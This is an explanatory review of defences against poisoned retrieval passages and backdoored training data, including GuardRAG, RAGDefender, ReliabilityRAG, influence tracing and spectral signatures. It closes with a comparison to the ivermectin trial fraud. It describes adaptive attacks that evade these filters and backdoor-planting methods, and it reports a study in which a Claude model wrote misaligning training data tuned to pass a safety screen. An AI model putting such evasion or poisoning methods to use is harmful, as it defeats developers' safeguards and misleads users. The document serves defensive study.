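*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that looks for a tight group of relevant passages and deletes it. The filter first retrieves ten passages instead of five, so that some genuine evidence is likely to remain after the deletion. It represents each passage as a point, with similar passages close together. If two passages are nearly identical (0.2 apart or less), it keeps only the one that ranked higher in the search.

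Next, the filter groups the remaining passages into clusters. To set a distance threshold, it measures how far each passage is from its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and finds the largest jump. For a question in the paper about an award that the footballer Peter Schmeichel won in 1992, the five planted passages were 0.32 to 0.36 from their nearest neighbours, and the other five were 0.61 to 0.95 from theirs. The largest jump was from 0.36 to 0.61, so the filter set its threshold at the midpoint, 0.49. The planted passages formed one cluster and the others stayed separate.

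The filter then gives every cluster of three or more passages a suspicion score:

suspicion = relevance × log(size + 1) / spread

Relevance is the similarity between the question and the centre of the cluster, size is the number of passages in the cluster, and spread is their average distance from the centre. For example, five passages with a relevance of 0.8 and a spread of 0.25 score 5.7, while three passages with a relevance of 0.7 and a spread of 0.45 score 2.2.

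The filter deletes the highest-scoring cluster. It has no minimum score, so it would delete the looser cluster if that were the only one and nobody had planted anything. Because relevance raises the score, the deleted cluster may also be the best evidence in the set.

There is good evidence that planted passages cluster. Jiao and colleagues examined 900 cases, covering three attacks on 100 questions from each of three question sets. In 896 cases, the planted passages were closer to each other on average than to the genuine ones. In 862, all the retrieved planted passages fell into a single cluster. But these attackers had not tried to make their passages differ. The test also used passages released with PoisonedRAG, which may carry the giveaway that Kumar and Sahaym found.

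### When honest sources agree

GuardRAG works well against the standard attack. With five PoisonedRAG passages planted for each question, GPT-4o's responses contained the attacker's answer for at most 8% of questions in each of the three sets when the filter was used, compared with 23% to 40% without it. The filter also deleted 3% to 10% of the genuine passages.

An attacker who knows the method does better. Jiao and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA with an older model, Llama-2-13B. They first split the five planted passages into groups of three and two with different content, but the attack succeeded only 6% of the time. The filter deletes only one cluster, yet it removed 99% of the planted passages, so the two groups must nearly always have merged into one cluster. In a stronger test, the attacker wrote 15 candidate passages and used feedback from the filter to choose five that were less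 alike. The filter then removed 72% of the planted passages, and attack success rose to 23%.

The filter can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to the search results, as might happen when several websites explain the same fact in their own words. GuardRAG deleted 35.6% of the genuine passages, and accuracy fell from 90% on ordinary results to 72%.

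Even on ordinary results, the filter deleted an average of 0.8 passages per question as suspicious clusters. A deleted cluster has three to ten passages, so the filter must have deleted a cluster for 8% to 27% of these questions. If attackers targeted one question in a thousand, at best about one deletion in 80 would remove planted passages.

An attack can also make the filter delete genuine evidence. For a question about which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, five planted passages named Montgomery County and four genuine ones named Lehigh County. All nine were about the same small town, so they formed one cluster and the filter deleted them all, leaving only an advertisement for apartments.

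A lower limit on the threshold might have prevented this. GuardRAG forms no clusters if its threshold is above 0.70, which is 80% of the average distance between genuine passages in a calibration sample. The Macungie threshold was 0.697, just below this limit. But in the main tests, genuine passages were only 0.65 to 0.68 apart on average. Setting the limit at 80% of those distances would have put it at about 0.53, and the filter would have kept both the genuine Macungie passages and the planted ones.

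### One or two planted documents

GuardRAG can't remove one or two planted passages because it ignores clusters of fewer than three. Lowering the minimum to two would let it delete pairs of planted passages, but also any two genuine passages that agree closely. It would still miss a single planted passage, which has no similar passage to be grouped with.

One document can be enough for an attacker. Lu and colleagues planted each ToxicRAG document on its own, and each presented the false answer as a recent correction to accepted knowledge. The attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of targeted questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS-MARCO. The MS-MARCO result is the most informative because that corpus had 9,139 clean passages and planted documents made up only about 1% of it. All four models that wrote the answers were small (eight billion parameters or fewer),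 and Lu and colleagues tested no defences.

The AV Filter (attention-variance filter) is designed to remove planted passages from search results. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) reason that one planted passage can outweigh nine genuine ones only if it has an unusually large influence on the answer. They estimate this influence from attention weights, numbers that indicate how heavily a language model draws on each earlier word as it writes. If attention is spread too unevenly across the passages, the filter deletes the one that receives the most. With ten passages and an assumed limit of 10% planted, it deletes at most one.

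Choudhary and colleagues planted one PoisonedRAG passage among ten and tested five models on three question sets. Attack success was between 5% and 30% without the filter and between 2% and 13% with the version of the filter that counts attention to every word. For GPT-4o, that version lowered accuracy on unattacked questions by 5 to 7 percentage points. OpenAI doesn't reveal GPT-4o's attention weights, so the filter used those of a smaller open model, Mistral-7B.

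The AV Filter needs at least two genuine passages that support the correct answer. If there is only one, it may attract most of the attention and the filter may delete it. The filter also assumes that planted passages are a minority, because several would share the attention and none would stand out.

### Deleting the largest group or keeping it

RAGDefender, described in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025), treats close resemblance as a sign of planting, as GuardRAG does. It first estimates how many of the retrieved passages are planted. For simple questions, it divides the passages into two clusters and uses shared keywords to judge which one is planted. It then finds the most similar pairs and deletes the passages that appear in them most often, up to the estimated number.

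On MS-MARCO, planted passages had an average similarity of 0.98 to each other, compared with 0.31 for genuine ones. This was a favourable test, because only one genuine passage per question contained the answer and the rest were loosely related. Honest sources that all answered the question would resemble each other more. The two-cluster method always deletes at least one passage, even if all are genuine. Kim and colleagues report that this rarely did harm on Natural Questions, where accuracy without an attack fell by 2% for Google's Gemini and did not measurably change for other models.

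*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has a language model answer the question from each document separately and discards documents that don't help. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked documents, since an attacker would find it harder to reach the top of a search engine's results.

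Shen and colleagues prove that ReliabilityRAG would keep exactly the genuine documents if its contradiction checks made no mistakes and fewer than half the documents were planted. In simulations with imperfect checks, it rarely kept a planted document until about three in ten were planted. It did little harm when no documents were planted. On a set of questions about recent news, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 76% with ReliabilityRAG and 77% without it.

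Jiao and colleagues compared the two approaches, using GPT-4o and ten retrieved passages. The table gives attack success rates.

| Planted passages | Question set | No defence | ReliabilityRAG | GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | HotpotQA | 32% | 16% | 6% |
| 3 of 10 | Natural Questions | 22% | 14% | 0% |
| 3 of 10 | MS-MARCO | 22% | 20% | 12% |
| 5 of 10 | HotpotQA | 30% | 46% | 8% |
| 5 of 10 | Natural Questions | 40% | 37% | 0% |
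| 5 of 10 | MS-MARCO | 23% | 40% | 2% |

ReliabilityRAG lowered attack success on all three question sets when there were three planted passages. With five, which is outside the conditions of its proof, it did worse than no defence on two of the sets. The planted passages were probably the largest group of passages that agreed with each other, so the system kept them and discarded genuine ones that contradicted them.

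GuardRAG has the lowest rate in every row, but its developers ran the comparison, and every question in it was under attack. On unattacked questions, the largest group of agreeing passages is usually right, so deleting it can remove the correct answer. Whether it is better to delete or keep that group therefore depends on how many of the retrieved passages are planted, which the operator doesn't know.

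### Attackers who know the defence

The developers of all four defences tested them against attacks designed to get past them. The next table shows attack success rates, except in the ReliabilityRAG row, which shows answer accuracy.

| Defence | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack | What the adaptive attacker did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardRAG | 6% | 23% | Chose planted passages that were less alike |
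| RAGDefender | 4–10% | 5–15% | Reworded passages or made them less similar |
| ReliabilityRAG (accuracy) | 55% | 58% | Made the false answer harder to recognise as a contradiction |
| AV Filter | 4–13% | 10–35% | Rewrote each passage repeatedly to spread attention more evenly |

RAGDefender's low figures don't show that it is the strongest defense, because the studies put very different amounts of effort into their attacks. Choudhary and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the model and the genuine passages, and it spent up to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) on each question. Its average success rate was 22%, on only 20 questions per set. Earlier attacks had worked on most of these questions, so the average for all questions would probably be lower. Kim and colleagues mostly tested rewording and left stronger attacks to future work.

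Shen and colleagues found that making the planted document harder to filter out weakened their attack. To avoid a contradiction, the document named both the right and wrong answers. When it ranked first in the search, ReliabilityRAG kept it for 72% of questions, up from 61% for the ordinary attack. But accuracy did not fall, because the model often chose the right answer.

### What the success rate leaves out

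GuardRAG and RAGDefender count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output. In one of GuardRAG's tests, 13% of GPT-5's outputs contained the attacker's answer and 99% contained the correct one, so at least 12% contained both. Some of these may have mentioned the false answer only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong's results for TrustRAG showed that this way of counting can hide the benefit of a filter.

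A low attack success rate can also hide damage to the evidence. In the Macungie example, GuardRAG deleted every passage that supported the right county, but the model still named it, probably because it had learned the answer in training. That test counts as a success for the defence, but a model asked about a company's private files would not have had the answer from training.

A system can also give a wrong answer other than the attacker's. In GuardRAG's hardest test, 23% of outputs contained the attacker's answer and 64% contained the correct one, so at least 13% contained neither. An operator comparing filters therefore needs to know how often answers are correct and supported by the passages the filter keeps, with and without an attack.

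### The same attack in two corpora

A filter's error rates also depend on the corpus. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested attacks that use two coordinated documents, too few for GuardRAG to act on. One document prepares the topic and the other contains harmful instructions, such as how to bypass a login system. Thornton planted them among 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security, and among 96,561 Wikipedia articles.

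Thornton called an attack stealthy if the retriever returned the planted documents for fewer than 30% of harmless test questions. Six of nine attacks were stealthy in the security corpus, but none of the nine were in Wikipedia. None of the 25 attacks in a larger test on 2,000 sampled Wikipedia documents were stealthy either. Words such as "bypass" and "injection" are common on a security site but rare in an encyclopedia, where the planted documents turned up even for harmless questions that touched on security. Thornton reports that detection difficulty differed between the corpora by a factor of 13 to 62.

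If nobody had been monitoring the searches, the harmful instructions would still have reached the model in the Wikipedia system. Thornton counted an attack as successful only if it was stealthy and the retriever returned both documents for the targeted question. All the Wikipedia attacks failed on stealth, but the retriever returned both documents every time.

Changing the retriever can stop some attacks before filtering. In the security corpus, a retriever that compared only meanings returned both planted documents in 19 of 50 attacks. When Thornton also had it score exact keyword matches, it did so in none of the 50. But on a smaller sample of the corpus, attackers who optimised for both kinds of matching succeeded in 20% to 44% of attempts.

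### The effective number of sources

All these filters have to decide how much weight agreement deserves. Five independent witnesses who give the same account are strong evidence, but five copies of one person's account are barely better than one. Statisticians make a similar adjustment when they survey people from the same household or school, whose answers tend to be alike. The effective number of sources is:

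effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of sources and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, the sources make mistakes independently and each counts as a separate source, but if ρ is 1, they are always wrong together and count as one.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If n independent estimates each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. A correlation of ρ between each pair multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number is how many independent estimates would give an equally precise average.

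| Number of sources | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.10 |

Five sources with a correlation of 0.9 count as about 1.1 independent sources. Adding more hardly helps an attacker, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 1.11 here. Making the sources more independent helps much more, since five sources with a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.8.

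ρ is hard to estimate because it measures whether sources make the same mistakes, and similar wording is only a rough guide to that. Two honest reporters who watched the same match may write nearly the same sentence, while an attacker can have a language model write five different passages that all come from one lie. Shared owners, servers or publication bursts are better evidence of dependence than similar wording. An operator could also check whether two sources have been wrong together on earlier questions, but a newly planted document has no such record.

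### Discounting or deleting

Discounting is usually safer than deleting because its mistakes do less harm. If ten newspapers print the same agency story, discounting keeps the story but counts it as roughly one source. That is about right even if every newspaper is honest, because an error by the agency would appear in all ten.

In the Macungie example, counting passages favours the false answer by five to four, and GuardRAG deleted the passages on both sides. If ρ were 0.9 within each group, the five planted passages would count as 1.09 sources and the four genuine ones as 1.08. This would show that the evidence was evenly divided, though not which county was right. The system could then search for more sources or tell the user that the existing ones disagree.

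A language model can't easily treat a passage as 0.2 of a source, so a simple approximation is to keep one passage from each cluster. GuardRAG already does this with near-identical passages. When Jiao and colleagues added near-copies of correct passages, the filter removed 27.2% of the genuine passages, mostly as duplicates, and accuracy stayed at 90%. When they added paraphrases, the filter deleted whole clusters and accuracy fell to 72%. The two tests differed in other ways, but they suggest that keeping one passage from each cluster preserves much of the useful evidence.

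The disadvantage of discounting is that one planted passage may also remain. In tests by Choudhary and colleagues, using GPT-4o with no defence, a single PoisonedRAG passage among ten produced the attacker's answer on 5% to 27% of questions. GuardRAG kept that rate at 8% or less against five such passages. Discounting might therefore raise the attacker's success rate on targeted questions by up to about 20 percentage points compared with GuardRAG. Deleting clusters lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on unattacked questions with paraphrased sources.

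If those figures held elsewhere, deleting would give more correct answers only where targeted questions were about as common as questions whose honest sources paraphrase one another. Targeted questions are surely much rarer in general web search. Deleting makes more sense where a false answer would do far more harm than a missing one, provided that the model declines to answer when it has no evidence left. An operator could also keep one passage per cluster and then run the AV Filter on the passages that remain, but none of these studies tested that.

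Discounting does not reduce the weight of a lone planted document, which counts as one full source. Several independent genuine sources would outweigh it, but they would also outweigh an honest report that a drug had just been withdrawn or a chief executive replaced. ToxicRAG's documents imitate such reports. To tell a real update from an invented one, a system has to check where the report came from or wait for an independent source to confirm it.

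## Screening training data for planted documents

Filters for search results compare a few passages about one question. A developer screening training data has no question to start from and may have a billion documents to check before training begins, while an attacker may need to plant only a few hundred.

### How few documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many planted documents it takes to install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Here the trigger was a short piece of text, and the behaviour was writing gibberish. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents in each model's training data.

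Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 planted documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, they saw no successful attack.

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The same 250 planted documents therefore made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to the attack's success when the number of planted examples stayed the same. So a bigger training set doesn't protect a model, and it makes planted documents harder to find because they make up a smaller share of the data.

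Gibberish is easy to measure, but an attacker could use it for little except sabotage. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Medicine*, studied false medical claims instead of a hidden trigger. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they inserted medical misinformation as 0.001% of a model's training data, and harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a developer relying on them would not have noticed the problem.

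Alber and colleagues then tried to catch harmful content in the model's answers by checking medical claims against a knowledge graph, a database of known relations such as which drugs treat which diseases. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful material. The review reports a positive predictive value of 81.3% for the check, although the review's other figures imply about 80%.

That value depends on how much of the test material was harmful. If half of it was, the check must also have flagged more than a fifth of the harmless material. At that rate, if 1% of answers in ordinary use were harmful, only about 4% of the check's flags would be correct. Checking answers does not require anyone to find the planted documents, but it only works for claims that the database covers, and it would not help against a backdoor that produces gibberish.

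### Two hundred and fifty in a billion

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* points out that having experts read a whole training set is impractical and far too expensive. Screening therefore has to be automatic. Suppose a developer screens a billion documents, 250 of them planted, with a test that matches the best performance of the classifier for paper-mill articles, a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 99%. The test would flag about 217 planted documents and 10 million genuine ones, so about one in 46,000 flagged documents would be planted.

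The next table applies the formula for positive predictive value to stricter tests with the same sensitivity.

| Specificity | Genuine documents flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 million | 0.002% |
| 99.9996% | 4,000 | 5% |
| 99.999978% | 220 | 50% |

For half the flagged documents to be planted, the test could wrongly flag only one genuine document in about 4.6 million. The middle row uses the false positive rate of about four in a million from the search for invented references in biomedical papers. That search was accurate because it checked each reference against a database, but no database lists which web pages are genuine.

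However, a developer may not need most flags to be right. A journal that retracts a paper because of a false flag wrongs its authors, whereas a developer can delete all 10 million flagged documents unread and lose only 1% of the data. Developers already discard much more. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), about training a language model small enough to run on personal devices, reports that removing duplicates alone cut 11.6% of the tokens.

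Deleting every flagged document would leave about 32 of the 250 planted ones. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 planted documents failed to install a backdoor, and even a test with a sensitivity of 60% would leave only that many. For preventing an attack, sensitivity therefore matters more than the huge number of false alarms. The false alarms matter most to someone who wants to find the planted documents and learn who wrote them.

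An attacker who expected mass deletion could plant about 1,900 documents so that 250 would survive. The lost 1% also wouldn't be a random sample. The paper-mill classifier flagged more than a third of Chinese cancer papers, and a filter with a similar tendency could remove most of what a model would learn about some subjects. The biggest uncertainty is the filter's sensitivity, because there is no reason to expect it to catch 87% of a new kind of planted document, as the classifier did with paper-mill papers.

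### What ordinary cleaning removes

Deduplication is the closest method in this field to Carlisle's search for copied patient records. Deduplication software compares documents and keeps one copy of any that match. It should stop an attacker who posts the same page hundreds of times, but not one who has a language model reword each copy.

Deduplication can also miss copies that sit inside different pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated planting short texts in the reader comments of real web pages, then ran the pages through the cleaning steps behind Dolma 3, a public training set. Deduplication did not change how many planted texts survived, probably because it compared whole documents.

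The other filters, which check such things as length, repetition, language and writing quality, removed most of the pages. Only 5.5% of the pages with planted text passed them all, compared with 7.2% of the pages with their original comments. The filters' 94.5% sensitivity is therefore misleading, because they reject nearly all pages of this kind and barely distinguish planted text from genuine text.

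Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that this removed unnatural strings, such as those used to trigger gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived with their meaning intact. Rewriting might therefore have stopped the attack that Souly and colleagues studied, but it would be much less useful against false medical text written in ordinary prose.

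### Looking for unusual examples

Developers can also flag examples that a language model predicts poorly. TAB-AUDIT did this for tables of results, using perplexity. For training text, developers can use perplexity or loss, a closely related measure of how badly a model predicts an example's answer after some training.

Both measures rely on planted text being strange, but it may be more ordinary than genuine text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a perplexity filter set to allow at most 5% false positives. It caught 2.8% of the planted examples in one dataset and none in another, whereas flagging 5% of examples at random would have caught about 5%. Ranking examples by loss gave an AUROC of 0.029 on one dataset and 0.000 on two others. An AUROC of zero means every planted example looked less suspicious than every genuine one.

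Reversing the score would have separated those two datasets perfectly. The planted examples were too easy to predict, much as some fabricated trials have groups that are too alike. But planted examples don't always have extreme scores. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), discarding the half of the training data with the highest loss removed 48% of the planted examples, about as many as discarding a random half would have removed.

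The spectral signatures method, first developed for image classifiers, looks for examples that are unusual in the same way. A trained model converts each example into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. If the planted examples share a trigger that the model has learned to recognise, their representations should all shift in the same direction. The method finds the direction along which the representations vary most and flags the examples furthest out along it. The most similar method in research fraud detection is the search for paper-mill templates, which also depends on fakes having something in common.

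A short formula shows why the method needs many planted examples. If a share p of the examples has shifted by a distance d, the variance along that direction is:

variance = ordinary variance + p(1 − p)d²

If the ordinary variance is 1 and the shift is 10, planting 20% of the examples adds 16 to the variance, and the direction stands out clearly. Planting 250 in a billion adds 0.000025, which would be too small to notice among the other differences between honest documents.

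The method can fail even when many examples are planted. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested it on three models that write software, using planted examples with no explicit trigger. The best F1 score (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value) was 0.34, in a dataset where 20% of the examples were planted. Flagging every example in that dataset would have scored 0.33. On data with nothing planted, the method flagged about 10% of the examples.

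The analyst also has to choose how many directions to examine. According to *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), the best number depends on the share of planted examples. Earlier studies often assumed they knew this share, but a real defender wouldn't.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 planted examples with 5,040 genuine ones from a mathematics dataset. It gave its outlier filters the same advantage by setting them to flag 2% of the total, about the share that was planted. Most versions of the filters found none of the planted examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 and missed more than half. The filters had little to detect because the planted examples resembled ordinary questions and answers on the right subject.

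### Tracing a behaviour back to its source

Influence methods estimate how much each training example contributes to a particular behaviour, whatever the example looks like. Meta-analysts do something similar when they drop one study at a time and recalculate the average. Retraining a language model once for every document would take too much computation, so researchers use an already trained model to estimate each document's effect.

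The estimate compares gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's parameters. In a model with only two parameters, a harmful answer might become more likely when the first rises by 3 and the second by 1. If training on example A raises them by 2 and 1, its score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, so it pushes the model towards the harmful answer. If example B lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 2, its score is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1, so it pushes the model slightly away. Fuller versions of the method also account for how changing one parameter alters the effect of changing others, which takes much more computing.

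In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested a simplified version on a known problem. Fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code can make it give harmful answers about subjects unrelated to programming. They collected such answers from two models and compared the answers' gradients with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure pieces of code. The AUROC was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model, which is not far above guessing.

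Speed is no longer the main obstacle. Reddy and colleagues processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. At that rate, a billion examples of similar length would take about 44 days, or less than a day on 400 processors.

Reddy and colleagues also removed the highest-scoring 20% of a public fine-tuning dataset and trained several models on the rest. The success rate of an automated attack on the models' safety training fell by up to 22%, and the models kept most of their abilities. The researchers work for DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, so an outside replication would be useful. As far as they knew, nobody had planted anything in the dataset, so the result doesn't show how many planted examples the method would remove.

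*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) measured this on models that summarise documents. Between 87% and 89% of the planted examples were among the 20% of examples with the most influence, and 71% to 73% were among the top 10%. Those sensitivities are high, but a developer who deleted the top 20% would lose a fifth of the data. The study instead passed those examples to a second filter that examined their meaning.

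Most of these methods also need an example of the bad behaviour to trace, and a backdoored model doesn't show that behaviour until someone uses the trigger. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) compared four kinds of query for finding the examples behind a backdoor in Qwen3-8B. Only a query with both the trigger and the harmful answer matched what the backdoor did, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't write that query. Finding the planted examples would be worthwhile, because removing exactly those examples and retraining cut the attack's success rate from about 81% to 5%.

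The estimates can also misidentify the cause of a behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly predicted the effect of removing or reweighting examples in a language model's training data. A developer would have to retrain the model without the suspect documents to be sure that they caused the behaviour.

Tracing is easier in a RAG system, because the investigator starts with a suspicious answer and only a few passages could have caused it. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports a sensitivity above 80%, with a false positive rate that can be kept below 10% by adjusting the method's settings. A 10% false positive rate would produce about 100 million false flags in a training set of a billion documents.

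### Documents that look harmless on their own

Developers also screen training data for harmful content, often by asking a language model to judge each example. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested a screen similar to those Anthropic uses. They told a Claude model to write training data that would pass the screen but make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in ways its developers don't want. Claude could practise against the screen and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by using fiction and role-play.

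The result shows that data can pass the screen and still be unsafe to train on, at least when the person supplying the data can test drafts against the screen. The researchers deliberately made the contest one-sided, so the result doesn't show how often such a screen misses harmful data that nobody has tuned to pass it. The screen is also only one of Anthropic's defences.

Less determined attempts can also pass screening. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) ran two widely used safety models on training data with a hidden bias against a particular group, conveyed through small shifts in wording and framing across thousands of examples. The models flagged only a small fraction of the creative writing, and they flagged it for general content problems unrelated to the bias.

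In these cases a better judge might still find something wrong in the documents. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder problem, in which planted data has little effect until somebody adds clean data. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned on 5,000 planted examples that contained no German never replied in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model replied in German to 72% of prompts that contained a certain name and to none of the prompts without it.

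Longer training doesn't explain this, because the model still gave no German replies after training for just as many steps on the planted examples alone. Training on twenty times as many planted examples, without clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of replies. Adding clean data also increased harmful behaviour in another experiment, where the rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present and didn't change under an ordinary prompt.

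Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on regression, which a simplified equation can illustrate:

trait = a × task + b × trigger

The trait is the planted behaviour, and a and b are the weights the model learns for the task and the trigger. In the planted examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data determine only the sum of a and b. The model tends to give the task most of the weight, so the trait doesn't appear when a user asks about something else. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which pushes a towards zero and leaves b to account for the rest. They act as a control group, letting the model learn the trigger's effect separately from the task's.

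If this is right, testing documents one at a time can't be enough, because the harm depends on what else is in the training set. Like publication bias, it doesn't show in any single document. Testing each source separately wouldn't solve the problem either. A developer who received the 5,000 planted examples from a contractor, fine-tuned a small model on them and checked its output for German would have approved them.

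The size of the risk in ordinary training is less certain. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, and even their most diluted German dataset contained about 5% planted examples. They also found that the effect needs a minimum number of planted examples, so it may not occur with a few hundred documents in a billion. Souly and colleagues worked with much smaller shares of planted data and found that the amount of clean data made little difference.

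A developer could test each new source after mixing it with clean data of the same kind, which would at least give a hidden backdoor the chance to form. But the developer could still miss it. In the German experiment, someone who tried every prompt with other names would have seen only normal replies.

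## Screening a whole evidence base: the ivermectin trials

In medicine, as in training data, the harm a false document does depends on the other documents it is pooled with. A meta-analysis averages the results of several trials, so one invented trial can change a conclusion that seems to rest on thousands of patients. This happened with ivermectin, a cheap antiparasitic drug that many doctors hoped would also treat COVID-19.

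### How the estimate changed

In early 2021 Andrew Hill, a researcher at the University of Liverpool, presented a meta-analysis in which ivermectin seemed to cut the risk of death by 83% (a risk ratio of 0.17). The journal editor Paul Sax recalls in NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022) that the researchers behind the largest trial had repeatedly assured Hill that their data were sound. By the time Hill's analysis appeared in print that July, additional trials had lowered the estimated reduction to 56%. Another meta-analysis, in the *American Journal of Therapeutics*, estimated a 62% reduction.

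Ahmed Elgazzar and five colleagues at two Egyptian universities posted the largest trial as a preprint in November 2020. They reported 600 participants and far fewer deaths with ivermectin. According to a news report quoted in EBGH's *Flawed ivermectin preprint highlights challenges of COVID drug studies* (2021), this trial accounted for 15.5% of the effect in the *American Journal of Therapeutics* meta-analysis.

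The usual safeguards didn't catch the problem with the Egyptian trial. That meta-analysis rated the trial's randomisation as satisfactory and found no sign of publication bias in a funnel plot. Excluding the trials it rated at higher risk of bias raised the apparent benefit from 62% to 71%.

The preprint linked to a password-protected data file on a paid website. Jack Lawrence, who was investigating the paper, bought a subscription and guessed the password, 1234. He then asked Nick Brown, one of the inventors of GRIM, for help. Brown reported in *Some problems in the dataset of a large study of Ivermectin* (steamtraen, 2021) that about 79 patients' records were near-copies of other patients' records. Some copies repeated the typing error "coguh" for cough. Others had one letter of the patient's initials changed, which makes an accidental paste unlikely. One patient was recorded as leaving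 hospital on 31 June, a date that doesn't exist. Among patients with milder disease, 25 in the ivermectin group had lost their sense of taste, compared with none in the control group.

Lawrence's own article in Grftr News, *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?*, describes further problems. The preprint reported four deaths among patients with milder disease on standard treatment, but the file had none. Almost half of the deaths occurred before the trial's stated start date. Some warning signs were visible without the file. Several standard deviations were impossible given the ranges in the same table, and the introduction contained a tortured phrase, "extreme intense respiratory syndrome".

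Brown concluded that the file could not be a true record of the study. The Egyptian researchers had not answered Lawrence's questions when he published. The preprint server withdrew the paper on 14 July 2021, citing "ethical concerns".

Hill, Garratt and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of Randomized Trials of Ivermectin to Treat SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, then dropped the Egyptian trial and a Lebanese one that also seemed to contain duplicate patients. They also left trials at high risk of bias out of the main analysis. The article still could not be corrected, so Hill's team replaced it with a new paper, *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022). The table also includes a result from a 2026 meta-analysis of 40 trials, *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*.

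| Evidence | Risk ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hill's first analysis, early 2021 | 0.17 | 0.08–0.35 |
| The analysis as first published, July 2021 | 0.44 | – |
| Without the two suspect trials and those at high risk of bias | 0.90 | 0.57–1.42 |
| The Egyptian trial alone | 0.08 | 0.02–0.35 |
| Trials at low risk of bias, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.56–1.66 |
| Hospital patients, 2026 | 0.94 | 0.74–1.20 |

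A risk ratio of 1 means no effect, so the large benefit disappeared, although the intervals still allow for a modest benefit or harm. The table doesn't show how much the Egyptian trial alone affected the result, because Hill and colleagues removed other trials at the same time.

### Leaving out one trial at a time

Leave-one-out analysis answers that question. The analyst removes one trial, recalculates the average, puts the trial back and repeats this for every other trial. Meta-analysts average risk ratios on a logarithmic scale, so the result without one trial is:

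log RR without the trial = (log RR of all trials − w × log RR of the trial) / (1 − w)

Here RR is the risk ratio and w is the trial's share of the total weight. The *American Journal of Therapeutics* meta-analysis had an overall risk ratio of 0.38. If the Egyptian trial's weight was 15.5% and its risk ratio was 0.08, the formula gives a log risk ratio of (−0.97 + 0.155 × 2.53) / 0.845, or about −0.68, which corresponds to a risk ratio of 0.51. Removing the most suspect trial would have cut the apparent benefit only from 62% to 49%. This is an approximation, because the other trials' relative weights can also change.

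The epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz found something similar when he reran two meta-analyses. According to Grftr News, removing the Egyptian trial reduced the effect considerably, but the benefit vanished only after he also removed another poor-quality trial. An analyst who removes one trial at a time can miss two bad trials, because each keeps the average high when the other is removed. Testing every pair would solve this but takes more work, since 15 trials form 105 pairs.

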